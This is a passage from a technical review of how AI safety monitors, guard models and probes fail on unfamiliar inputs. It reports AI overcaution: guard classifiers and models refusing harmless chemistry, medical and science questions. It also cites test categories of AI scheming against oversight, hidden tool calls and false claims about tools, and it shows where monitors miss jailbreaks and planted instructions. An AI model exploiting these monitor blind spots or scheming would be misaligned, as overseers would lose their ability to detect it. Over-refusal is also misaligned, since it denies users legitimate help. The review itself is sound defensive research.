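Small gaps between the two accuracy columns mean little, because the columns use different samples from each dataset and deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts. Large gaps are easier to interpret for datasets with a single class. Enron consists of harmless business emails, and the probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of those it was tested on when its training data included other Enron emails, compared with 17.4% when it included none. Mosscap consists of password-extraction attempts, and leaving it out of training raised the miss rate from 0.5% to 20.6%.

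The probe's false-alarm rate averaged 6.8% across the five harmless datasets, but ranged from 0.4% on a set of simple instructions to 17.4% on Enron. Detection rates also varied widely. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct harmful requests, yet the probe detected 90.8% of those in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench. It detected 98.9% of the planted instructions in the InjecAgent dataset, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

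Fomin gives the pooled AUROC a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915, which covers only the uncertainty from sampling prompts within these datasets. Someone about to deploy the probe needs to know how it would do on a new source, and the spread between datasets is a much better guide to that.

The pooled AUROC also mixes the two kinds of failure from the previous section. It compares harmful and harmless scores from 17 separately trained probes. If one probe's scores are all too high on its left-out dataset, pooled AUROC falls even if that probe ranks the dataset's prompts perfectly. Some of the drop to 0.912 may be threshold failure. Ranking clearly failed on some datasets too, since AUROC within a single dataset went as low as 0.655. The best threshold for a left-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so no single threshold would have suited them all.

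Fomin also held out entire categories. Accuracy on direct harmful requests was 71.1% when only one of AdvBench and HarmBench was left out of training, and fell to 44.6% when both were. The two are similar enough that training on one helps with the other, so a test with held-out sources can still overstate how well a monitor handles a new kind of harm. For jailbreaks and planted instructions, removing the rest of the category lowered accuracy by a percentage point or less. Removing all the harmless datasets at once raised the false-alarm rate by 3.7 points.

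### How a classifier learns the source

All the Mosscap samples are harmful, and all begin with the same system prompt, which gives the model a secret password and forbids revealing it. A classifier can therefore label the whole dataset correctly by recognizing this system prompt, without learning anything about attempts to extract a password. Training doesn't penalize this shortcut, and a random test set doesn't expose it, because the system prompt is just as reliable a sign of harm there. The shortcut fails when a harmless question follows the same system prompt or a password-extraction attempt follows a different one.

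When every item in a dataset has the same label, a monitor can learn a shortcut, because anything that identifies the dataset also gives the label. In Fomin's collection, 11 of the 17 datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, and a classifier trained to name the dataset from activations was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Including both labels in a dataset doesn't remove the problem, since its harmful and harmless items can also differ in length, format or origin. For five mixed datasets, the average gap between cross-validation and source-held-out accuracy was still 12.5 points.

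To look for shortcuts directly, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Ideally each feature stands for one concept. Fomin trained a linear classifier on these features and then retrained it with each dataset left out in turn. For each feature,

retention = the smallest value, over all left-out datasets, of (weight without that dataset / weight with all datasets)

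A retention near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever datasets are used for training. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. The cutoff is arbitrary. Lowering it to 0.3 reduces Llama's share to 14%, and raising it to 0.7 increases the share to 56%. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts would have passed a simpler check for features that are active much more often on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was left out of training.

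To test whether these shortcuts cause the drop in performance, Fomin deleted all 14. AUROC changed by just 0.1 points, probably because other features carry the same information, and he does not claim that the shortcuts cause the drop. The percentages show that many important features depend on particular datasets, but an operator can't repair a monitor by deleting them.

Fomin tried seven standard fixes, the last one on Gemma and the others on Llama. None came close to closing the gap:

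| Fix | How it works | Change in accuracy on left-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | Trains the monitor on features from which a second classifier cannot identify the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Subspace projection | Deletes the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Inverse-frequency weighting | Gives samples from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
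| Inverse-square-root weighting | Does the same less strongly | −0.5 |
| Category weighting | Balances categories of attack instead of datasets | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balances harmful and harmless samples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Removing shortcuts | Sets the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

The projection result helps explain why the fixes failed. Deleting 16 random directions left accuracy almost unchanged, so the loss of 1.75 points came from deleting the directions that identify the dataset, which evidently also help identify harm. Accuracy changed far more on individual datasets, rising by 21.4 points on one collection of emails with planted instructions and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Domain-adversarial training was similarly unstable, and Fomin found no settings that both improved accuracy and gave consistent results across runs.

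All of these probes read prompts. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) reports a similar failure for classifiers of model outputs. In a public competition, teams had to label a language model's reasoning as safe or unsafe. The training texts were long and in one language, while the test texts averaged about five steps and covered more than 15 languages. A fine-tuned language model had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.834 in validation and 0.448 on the test data. A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies scored lower in validation (0.793) but higher on the test data (0.500).

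In Condrey's results, choosing by validation score picked the wrong one of the two best methods. Condrey also concludes that validation and test scores were inversely related, but the results don't support this, because the two methods with the lowest validation scores also had the lowest test scores. A useful feature can also be completely absent from the test data. In a related task from the same competition, telling human from AI solutions, a "Final Answer" marker appeared in 93.6% of the training texts, which were all about mathematics, and in none of the test texts.

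### New prompts for existing guard models

Guard models usually arrive already trained, so an outside tester needs prompts that their developers cannot have used. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Accuracy was lower on the new prompts for all nine models with separate figures. Five of them illustrate the range:

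| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |

The two columns have different mixtures of prompts. Only 10 of the 145 new prompts are harmless, compared with about 500 of the 1,300 public ones, so accuracy on the new prompts mostly measures how often a monitor detects harmful prompts. Young's totals allow a rough correction for this difference. Qwen3Guard labelled 49 of the new prompts correctly, so it detected between 29% and 36% of the harmful ones, depending on how many of those 49 were harmless. It detected about 90% of the harmful public prompts. The drop is far too large to be explained by the different mixtures or by Young's 8.2-point margin of error.

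For Granite Guardian 3.2-5B, the same correction gives about 50% on public prompts and between 46% and 53% on new ones, so its detection rate may not have fallen at all. That steadiness is of little use to an operator, because the model also wrongly refused 25.7% of harmless prompts. Young reports that it let through 12.5% of harmful prompts. If it correctly flagged about half, its answers to the remaining harmful prompts, more than a third of the total, must have been ones that Young's software could not read as either verdict. Young observed that the model sometimes replied to a prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it. The newer Granite Guardian 3.3-8B lost 37.9 points, so not all Granite Guardian models held steady.

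Young suggests that the developers may have trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the results cannot prove it. The new prompts are also harder. Many present a harmful request as business or research, and Young chose styles that seemed likely to succeed. Some are ambiguous. In one, a supposed vendor asks how to get access to a company's vendor database, which a real vendor might also ask. The test therefore changes the source, style and difficulty of the prompts together. It is strong evidence that a score on public prompts does not carry over to prompts like these, but weak evidence about the cause. It also gives almost no information about false alarms, because it includes only 10 harmless prompts. A guard model that flagged none of them could still have a false-alarm rate of 26%.

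### Specialized products and general models

If specialized training produces shortcuts, a general language model with a simple instruction might cope better with unfamiliar inputs. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) tested this with a benchmark called BELLS. In January and February 2025, it compared five specialized products with general models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which were told to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. The benchmark has 990 direct prompts, split equally into harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions of prompts. The final score gives 25% of the weight to detecting direct harmful prompts, 25% to detecting harmful prompts in jailbreak form, and 50% to avoiding false alarms on harmless direct prompts.

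The general models scored higher than all five products. Two of the products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, detected none of the direct requests in some of the most dangerous categories, including weapons of mass destruction. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* also reports that specialized products flagged questions in a familiar jailbreak template even when they were about a hot chocolate recipe. The products had apparently learned to recognize the template, a shortcut of the kind Fomin describes.

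The comparison is somewhat unfair to the products. The tested versions of LLM Guard and Prompt Guard look for jailbreaks, so they miss plain harmful questions partly because they weren't designed to catch them. The researchers reply that a filter in real use would have to handle both. The best product, NVIDIA's NeMo, was a general model (GPT-3.5) with a longer prompt, which fits their argument that general ability matters more than specialized training.

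General models used as monitors through a prompt are also sensitive to the wording of the instruction. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four instructions for detecting prompt attacks. Detection of planted instructions ranged from 11%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, to 93%, with a false-alarm rate of 18.9%. The instruction with the highest detection rate told the model to act as a security analyst. With that instruction, the model flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. A test result for a prompted model therefore applies only to the exact prompt used, and the developer should fix the prompt in advance along with the threshold.

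The systems in BELLS are now old. Its successor, *BELLS-O* (2026), covers 33 systems from 17 developers, including newer guard models and general models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It measures cost and delay as well as both error rates, repeats the content-moderation tests five times, and reports a 95% interval for every rate on its leaderboard.

### Harmless specialist text

An average false-alarm rate is most misleading for harmless work in a dangerous-sounding field. An early example is *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which describes classifiers trained for Anthropic to block information about chemical weapons. On 5,000 random conversations from the company's chatbot, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. On 1,000 everyday questions about chemistry, they blocked 3.4% beyond what the model itself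 refused. They wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions mostly at school and undergraduate level, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which are at graduate level.

Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best detection while keeping false alarms within set limits on two other datasets, WildChat and OR-Bench. WildChat contains real chatbot conversations, and OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Neither focuses on advanced chemistry, so the limits did not protect chemists from false alarms. The researchers attribute the false alarms on GPQA to the difficulty of the material, and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of them at the same detection rate.

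These classifiers are no longer current, but newer models draw the same complaint. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that a newer Anthropic model refused routine questions about inherited metabolic diseases and preclinical medical exam questions, at rates well above the average of under 5% of sessions that Anthropic gives for its biology and chemistry classifier. The researchers could test only the finished product, so they could not tell whether the classifier or the model itself was responsible, which is a general problem for outside tests of this kind. *SciHazard* (2026), for example, found that GPT-5.4 refused 26.0% of harmless science questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 74.8% of them but only 54.5% of the harmful ones. These figures measure the models' own refusals, not the error rate of any monitor.

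*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tests monitors on 1,100 high-risk medical queries and 1,000 harmless clinical questions. Two of its detection percentages don't match the counts beside them, so the detection rates below come from the counts.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 98.6% | 7.4% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-3B | 96.6% | 3.8% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 94.9% | 5.3% |
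| OpenAI moderation | 46.0% | 0.2% |

For a sample of 1,000 harmless questions, the 95% interval for Llama Guard's false-alarm rate is about 6% to 9%. A hospital that sends 10,000 harmless questions a day would therefore get about 600 to 900 false alarms. The detection rates are much higher than in Young's test, where Llama Guard 3-1B detected 57.6% of harmful prompts and ShieldGemma-2B detected 44.9%. The two studies used different prompts and may have set up the models differently.

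The main evidence for law and finance comes from *ExpGuard* by Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), who collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts around them. Three other language models labelled the results, and an item was kept only if at least two agreed on the exact category. The test set has 964 financial, 771 medical and 540 legal items. Experts from a bank checked the financial labels and mostly agreed with them, but no doctors or lawyers checked the others.

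Choi and colleagues focused mainly on misses but report F1, which does not separate misses from false alarms. WildGuard, the strongest existing guard model on prompts, had F1 scores of 84.8% on financial prompts, 81.0% on medical and 88.0% on legal. OpenAI's moderation service scored 1.0% or less in all three, so it must have missed nearly everything. Its 46.0% detection rate on the other medical test suggests that the two tests define harm differently, although the versions of the service may also differ. One of the legal prompts that Choi and colleagues count as harmful is about excluding people with diverse viewpoints from a jury. A service whose policy doesn't cover such advice would not flag the prompt even if it interpreted every term correctly.

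The researchers' own guard model, ExpGuard, scored 93.3% on prompts overall, compared with 84.4% for WildGuard. But they made its specialist training examples with the same procedure as the test set, so this tests the model on a familiar source. When they retrained ExpGuard without any specialist examples, which amounts to leaving that source out, its score on prompts fell to 85.3%, less than a point above WildGuard's. Its score on replies fell only from 92.7% to 92.0%, still far above WildGuard's 77.4%. The specialist examples therefore explain most of ExpGuard's lead on prompts but very little of its lead on replies.

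## Training and designing a monitor for unfamiliar inputs

A developer who expects unfamiliar inputs can train the monitor on more varied material, change how a probe combines its scores for individual tokens, add an anomaly detector, or send uncertain cases to a slower second check. Each of these can catch harm that a standard monitor misses, but can also add false alarms, often on traffic that the main reported result doesn't cover.

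### Varying the written policy during training

An operator should be able to give a guard model such as Llama Guard a new policy by replacing its list of forbidden categories. But if the list was nearly the same in every training example, the model could have learned to label those examples correctly without using the list.

*Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) looked for this problem by comparing five guard models with the general models they were built from. Every model was given the policy for each test. Aegis 2.0, a public collection of prompts, has 12 categories close to those in the guard models' training. FinancialRisk has eight categories from finance, such as professional misconduct and disclosure of confidential information. Llama Guard 3-8B had an F1 of 0.77 on Aegis and 0.65 on FinancialRisk, while its general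 model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had 0.83 and 0.81. On the financial prompts, the two had almost the same precision (80% and 79%), but the guard model detected 55% of the harmful prompts and the general model 83%. Safety training seems to have made the model worse at applying a new policy. The smallest pair was an exception, as Llama Guard 3-1B had a higher F1 than its general model (0.58 and 0.54).

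Their remedy, Augmented Policy Training (APT), doubles the 24,096 training prompts by adding versions with altered policies. One alteration deletes one to five categories at random. If the prompt is harmful, at least one category it violates stays in the list, and the guard model has to find it under its new number. In the other alteration, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrites the policy to forbid a harmless prompt and the label changes to unsafe, so a model that ignores the policy will get the example wrong.

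Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in several ways and tested it on FinancialRisk:

| Training | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (general model) | 38% | 98% | 0.54 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 99% | 55% | 0.71 |
| Same, with duplicated examples | 99% | 51% | 0.67 |
| Category deletion only | 98% | 64% | 0.77 |
| Policy rewriting only | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |
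| Both (APT) | 90% | 78% | 0.83 |

Duplicating the examples did not help, so the gain came from the altered policies rather than the amount of data. On Aegis, APT and ordinary fine-tuning both scored 0.87.

APT increases false alarms more than the precision column suggests. Liu and colleagues count 4 false alarms on FinancialRisk after ordinary fine-tuning and 59 after APT. Their figures imply that roughly 700 of the 2,333 test prompts are harmful, so the false-alarm rate rose from about 0.2% to about 3.6%. If 1% of traffic were harmful, precision would fall from about 70% to about 18%. Lowering the ordinary model's threshold might give some of the same extra detection, but the paper doesn't test this. The APT model does seem to use the policy, however, because a lower threshold could not explain its improvement in naming the violated category, where F1 rose from 0.02 to 0.39.

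Results for a second model, Gemma-2-2B, are weaker. APT raised Gemma's detection rate on the financial prompts from 61% to 81% but cut its precision from 97% to 80%, and the resulting F1 of 0.80 was no better than the general model's 0.81. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 harmful prompts with some unfamiliar categories, APT raised Llama's detection rate from 62% to 78% but lowered Gemma's from 64% to 57%. The developers also used another 800 FinancialRisk prompts for validation, so the financial policy was not entirely new to them. All the tests used English prompts, so they provide little evidence about monitors of replies or code.

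Policy rewriting alone made the model flag far too much, probably because every rewritten policy forbids more than the original. Liu and colleagues did not rewrite policies to permit harmful prompts, because one prompt can break several rules and each would need careful editing. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) describes a guard model for images whose training data includes 1,908 pairs, each showing the same image with one policy that blocks it and one that allows it. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, also balance violations with permitted cases when they train a guard model for an agent's tool calls. Their final system rejected fewer harmless requests than an agent that simply had the policy in its prompt.

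How well such training generalizes depends on how different the new material is. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) reports that a guard model that compares a web agent's actions with a written policy averaged 90.8% accuracy on domains left out of training, compared with about 93% on familiar ones. But all of these domains came from the same benchmark. *UniGuard* (2026) found that adding policies from one benchmark's training data raised a small guard model's score on that benchmark's test data from 64.78 to 70.26, but the gains on two other benchmarks were minor.

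### Probes on very long inputs

A developer who trains a probe also decides how to combine thousands of token scores into one. This choice may matter little on short inputs but determine whether the probe works on long ones. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using harmful prompts of under 10,000 tokens. They then tested the probes on prompts made mostly of code from public repositories, with a request placed at the beginning, at the end or before the last repository. The harmless prompts in this test averaged over 900,000 tokens.

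A linear probe averages over all tokens, so a harmful request of 100 tokens makes up 10% of the average in a 1,000-token prompt but only 0.01% in a 900,000-token prompt. The probe missed 13.7% of short harmful prompts and 99.1% of long ones.

An attention probe gives more weight to the tokens that matter most. For one attention head (one set of learned weights), the score is

score = Σⱼ aⱼ (v·yⱼ), with aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·yₖ)

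where yⱼ is token j's activations after a small neural network has processed them, q and v are learned weights, and aⱼ is the share of attention that token j receives. Suppose q·y is 5 higher for harmful tokens than for harmless ones, which gives each about 148 times the weight. The 100 harmful tokens then receive 94% of the attention in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 1.6% in a prompt of 900,000. Each harmless token has little weight, but there are so many that together they outweigh the request. This probe missed 10.0% of short harmful prompts and 87.9% of long ones. Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long inputs, but their own results show none at all on the long harmless prompts.

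Their MultiMax probe takes the highest token score for each head and adds these up. Harmless text can't lower a maximum, but a longer prompt is more likely to contain a harmless token that scores high by accident. As a compromise, their preferred design computes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the highest, so a request keeps its full weight however long the prompt is.

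| Monitor | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Ordinary short prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 0.4% | 7.8% | 0.3% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 1.1% |
| Attention in windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
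| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 6.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches automatically for better programs, designed a probe that nearly matches an attention probe trained on long prompts. The windowed probe also comes close, and the attention probe trained on long prompts cost 22 times as much to train. The windowed probe detects nearly all the long harmful prompts, but it flags 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, compared with 0.3% for the ordinary attention probe. Most traffic is presumably short and harmless, so switching from the ordinary attention probe to the windowed probe could more than double an operator's false alarms.

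Some of these failures may come from the threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold on data without any long prompts. An attention probe that misses 88% of long harmful prompts and flags none of the harmless ones might give lower scores to all long prompts, and MultiMax might give them higher scores. They don't report AUROC for long prompts, so it is unknown how much of the failure comes from poor ranking. A separate threshold for long inputs would be easy to try before redesigning a probe.

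The windowed design solved the problem of length but helped little with other problems. It missed 26.3% of conversations that turned harmful over several turns, compared with 35.9% for the ordinary attention probe, and 42.5% of attack requests rewritten as stories, compared with 43.4%. It also flagged 11.5% of harmless conversations about security, compared with 3.3% for the ordinary probe, but these percentages are consistent with a test set of only 61 conversations. Seven false alarms in 61 would give a 95% interval of about 5% to 22%.

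Kramár and colleagues also combine all the error rates into one figure that gives false alarms on ordinary traffic the most weight. It is 2.64% for the windowed probe, 3.53% for the ordinary attention probe and 6.18% for the linear probe. Another variant of their probe scores 2.50%, which is worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%), although they claim it outperforms every language model they tested. The probes' main advantage is their cost, which is more than 10,000 times lower than the language models'. Training each probe from 100 random starting points and keeping the best on validation data improved the result by only 0.3 points in the median case, compared with a difference of 3.9 points between the linear probe and the best design.

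### Adding an anomaly detector

An anomaly detector checks whether a conversation resembles its training data, whereas a guard model checks whether the conversation is harmful. The detector may therefore flag a new kind of harm that a guard model would miss, provided the conversation differs enough from the training data.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained their own guard models on data that leaves out certain kinds of harm, because it is hard to find a kind that is new to existing guard models. Their benchmark, MOOD, has a training set of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from a public collection, a language model wrote the replies with varying degrees of harmful intent, and another model judged how harmful the replies were. A second training set has 533,620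 general instruction-following examples.

The test data include 2,160 safe and 784 unsafe conversations of the same sort as the training data, plus seven kinds of failure absent from training. In four kinds, the prompts are unfamiliar: jailbreaks, false claims that a failed or missing tool worked, tool calls hidden from the user, and insecure code. In the other three, ordinary prompts receive unusual replies: scheming against oversight, extreme flattery, and advice meant to control the user. Feng and colleagues used a language model as a judge to search samples of the training data for each kind. It found matches in under 1% of conversations for most kinds, but in 7.8% for controlling advice. The researchers attribute most of the matches to mistakes by the judge.

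One of their anomaly scores is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σⱼ log p(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁))

Here p is the model's probability for token xⱼ given the tokens before it, and n is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 8 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as in a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the model on safe conversations only, so unusual conversations should have higher perplexity.

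Another score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's activations lie from those of the safe training conversations:

distance = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

In this formula, h is the list of activations in the guard model's last layer at the last token, μ is the mean of h over the safe training conversations, and Σ is the covariance matrix of h over those conversations, which describes how the activations vary individually and together. In one dimension, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If two activations are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 10, differing from the mean by 10 in only the first gives a distance of 10, while the same difference in only the second gives a distance of 1.

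Feng and colleagues add the scores together:

combined score = guard score + λ × anomaly score

λ is chosen, without using unfamiliar data, as the largest value that does not reduce detection of familiar harm at a 1% false-alarm rate. By design, then, the detector does not worsen performance on familiar conversations. The false alarms it adds come from harmless conversations that are unlike the training data. MOOD includes 500 of these, made by translating safe conversations into Swahili.

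The table shows results for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, with the threshold set so that 1% of familiar safe conversations exceed it.

| Conversations flagged | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
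| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Harmless Swahili | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

Feng and colleagues report that the detectors raise the guard model's average detection across familiar and unfamiliar harm from 38.8% to 44.8% with Mahalanobis distance and 45.7% with both scores. For the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, the gain is about the same but detection starts lower, rising from 31.3% to 38.1% with Mahalanobis distance and 39.2% with both.

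Most of the gain comes from jailbreaks, scheming and flattery. Perplexity is an average over tokens, so it dilutes the signal from a few unusual tokens, as a linear probe does. Flattery makes many tokens unusual, while a false claim about a tool may affect only a few. Mahalanobis distance gave the largest relative gains on tool use and insecure code, whose activations lie far from those of familiar conversations, but the guard model combined with it still missed over 90% of these failures. The main lesson for someone building a code monitor is that a guard model trained on ordinary conversations can detect nearly all familiar harm and still flag none of 1,998 insecure programs.

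The detectors' gain also looks smaller because an operator could get a similar improvement by accepting one more false alarm per 100 familiar harmless conversations. On the paper's average, the guard model alone detects 44.1% at a 2% false-alarm rate, about what Mahalanobis distance achieves at 1%. However, adding Mahalanobis distance at 2% raises the average to 56.3%, so the detector is more useful to an operator who can tolerate that rate.

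A change in harmless traffic can raise the false-alarm rate. The rate on Swahili was 98.4%, so if 5% of an operator's harmless conversations were in Swahili, the overall rate would rise from 1% to 5.9%, and more than four in five false alarms would be in Swahili. When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis detector, the false-alarm rate on Swahili fell to 7.6%, and average detection stayed at 44.8%.

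A one-dimensional example shows how so few conversations can have such an effect. Suppose 40,000 training conversations have a standard deviation of 1, and 20 new ones lie 60 units from the mean. Adding them raises the variance from 1 to about 2.8 and the standard deviation to about 1.7, so a conversation 60 units away is now about 36 standard deviations from the mean instead of 60. This makes Swahili less unusual to the detector but doesn't teach it that Swahili is harmless. Harmful conversations in Swahili presumably become less unusual too, but Feng and colleagues did not test any. The repair also requires someone to notice the false alarms and confirm that the new conversations are harmless, and the operator has to repeat it for each new kind of harmless work.

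MOOD lacks harmless counterparts, such as harmless requests in jailbreak form, for most of its unfamiliar failures. Part of the detectors' gain may therefore come from flagging anything in an unfamiliar form, and the Swahili result suggests that this is a real problem. Luo and colleagues avoided it by transforming both harmful and harmless prompts.

Other ways to measure unfamiliarity did worse. Feng and colleagues trained five guard models and used the highest of their scores, hoping the models would disagree about unusual conversations. They mostly agreed, and average detection on the unfamiliar kinds was 29.5%, slightly below that of a single guard model. A general model that rated conversations from 0 to 100 against a written policy detected only 50.1% of familiar harm. It rated a few safe conversations very badly, which pushed the threshold to an extreme. With the other five base models,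 this method detected nothing at a 1% false-alarm rate. General models may apply a new policy better than guard models, as Liu and colleagues found, but their scores can be too coarse for a strict limit on false alarms.

Feng and colleagues also claim that a small guard model with anomaly detectors can match one 20 times its size without them. This holds for Qwen2.5, where average detection on the unfamiliar kinds was 29.9% for the smallest model with both detectors and 28.5% for the largest without, but not for Gemma 2, where the figures were 27.4% and 32.9%.

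### Whether more varied training data is enough

A simpler way to handle unfamiliar harm is to train on more kinds of it. Feng and colleagues tested this by moving some of MOOD's unfamiliar failures into the training data. For each kind of failure, they trained a guard model on the original data plus the other six kinds and measured how many of the left-out failures it detected. They also trained six guard models, each on the original data plus one of those six kinds, and counted a failure as detected by the "union" if any of the six flagged it. If the model trained on all six kinds detects more failures than the union, the variety itself must have helped, beyond the similarity between any two kinds.

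| Kind left out (Gemma 2 9B) | Original training | Union of six models | One model, six extra kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

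Feng and colleagues conclude that training on a variety of harms improves detection of only some kinds, and that developers should not rely on it alone. The result for insecure code supports this conclusion, since adding six kinds of harm to the training data raised detection to only 1.9%. But comparing the single model with the union of six models is too strict a test, because each of the six has its own 1% false-alarm rate. Together they could flag up to 6% of safe conversations, while the single model flags 1%. Part of the union's extra detection comes from allowing more false alarms, so the benefit of variety is probably larger than the table shows.

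Training on varied data also detected more left-out failures on average than adding anomaly detectors. The model trained on six extra kinds detected 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both detectors, and varied training also had the higher average for the other five base models. Part of this advantage comes from similarities between the extra kinds and the left-out failures, such as the two kinds involving tools, whereas anomaly detectors need no examples of new harm. Feng and colleagues do not report how often the models with varied training flag harmless Swahili, so the two approaches' false alarms on unfamiliar traffic can't be compared. They also did not test varied training and anomaly detectors together, although a developer could easily use both.

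### A cheap check followed by a costlier one

Many operators can't afford to run their best monitor on everything. They can run a cheap check on all items and send only the suspicious ones to a better and more expensive check, an arrangement called a cascade. Suppose the cheap check flags a share d₁ of harmful items and f₁ of harmless ones. Of the items it passes on, the second check flags d₂ of the harmful and f₂ of the harmless. If the system acts only when both checks flag an item, then

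detection rate = d₁ × d₂

false-alarm rate = f₁ × f₂

share sent on = πd₁ + (1 − π)f₁

average cost = c₁ + (share sent on) × c₂

where π is the base rate and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of checking one item. The cheap check can have a high false-alarm rate because its flags only trigger another check. But it must miss very little, because the second check never sees what the cheap one lets through.

Suppose a company's low-compute first check flags 98% of harmful scripts and 10% of harmless ones. Its second check would flag 90% of harmful scripts and 1% of harmless ones if it ran on all scripts, but it runs only on those the first check flags. If the two checks make errors independently, the scripts flagged by both include 88.2% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the harmless ones. If 1% of all scripts are harmful, the second check runs on only 10.9% of them.

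Independence is usually too optimistic because the same odd but harmless script can confuse both checks. Let g₁ and g₂ be their false-alarm rates on all harmless scripts, and ρ the correlation between their false alarms. Then

false-alarm rate = g₁g₂ + ρ√(g₁(1 − g₁)g₂(1 − g₂))

With false-alarm rates of 10% and 1%, a correlation of only 0.1 between the two checks raises the cascade's false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.4%. A correlation of 0.3 raises it to 1%, so the cheap check saves money but removes none of the second check's false alarms. The same correlation helps detection, because the two checks tend to detect the same harmful scripts. If the cheap check flagged every harmful script that the second one would, the cascade would detect the full 90%.

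Under distribution shift, a cascade can't detect a larger share of harmful scripts than its weaker check does. If the first check, which uses less compute, flags 40% of a new kind of harmful script, the cascade can't detect more than 40%, however good the second check is. A shift in harmless scripts first increases the second check's workload. If the first check starts flagging 30% of them instead of 10%, the second check has almost three times as much to read, and false alarms triple if it wrongly flags the same share of the harmless scripts it reads as before.

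The effect is reversed when either check can raise the alarm alone, as when an operator runs an anomaly detector beside a guard model. If the errors are independent, the combined false-alarm rate is f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂, so two monitors with rates of 1% give almost 2%. The detection rate also rises, to 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂).

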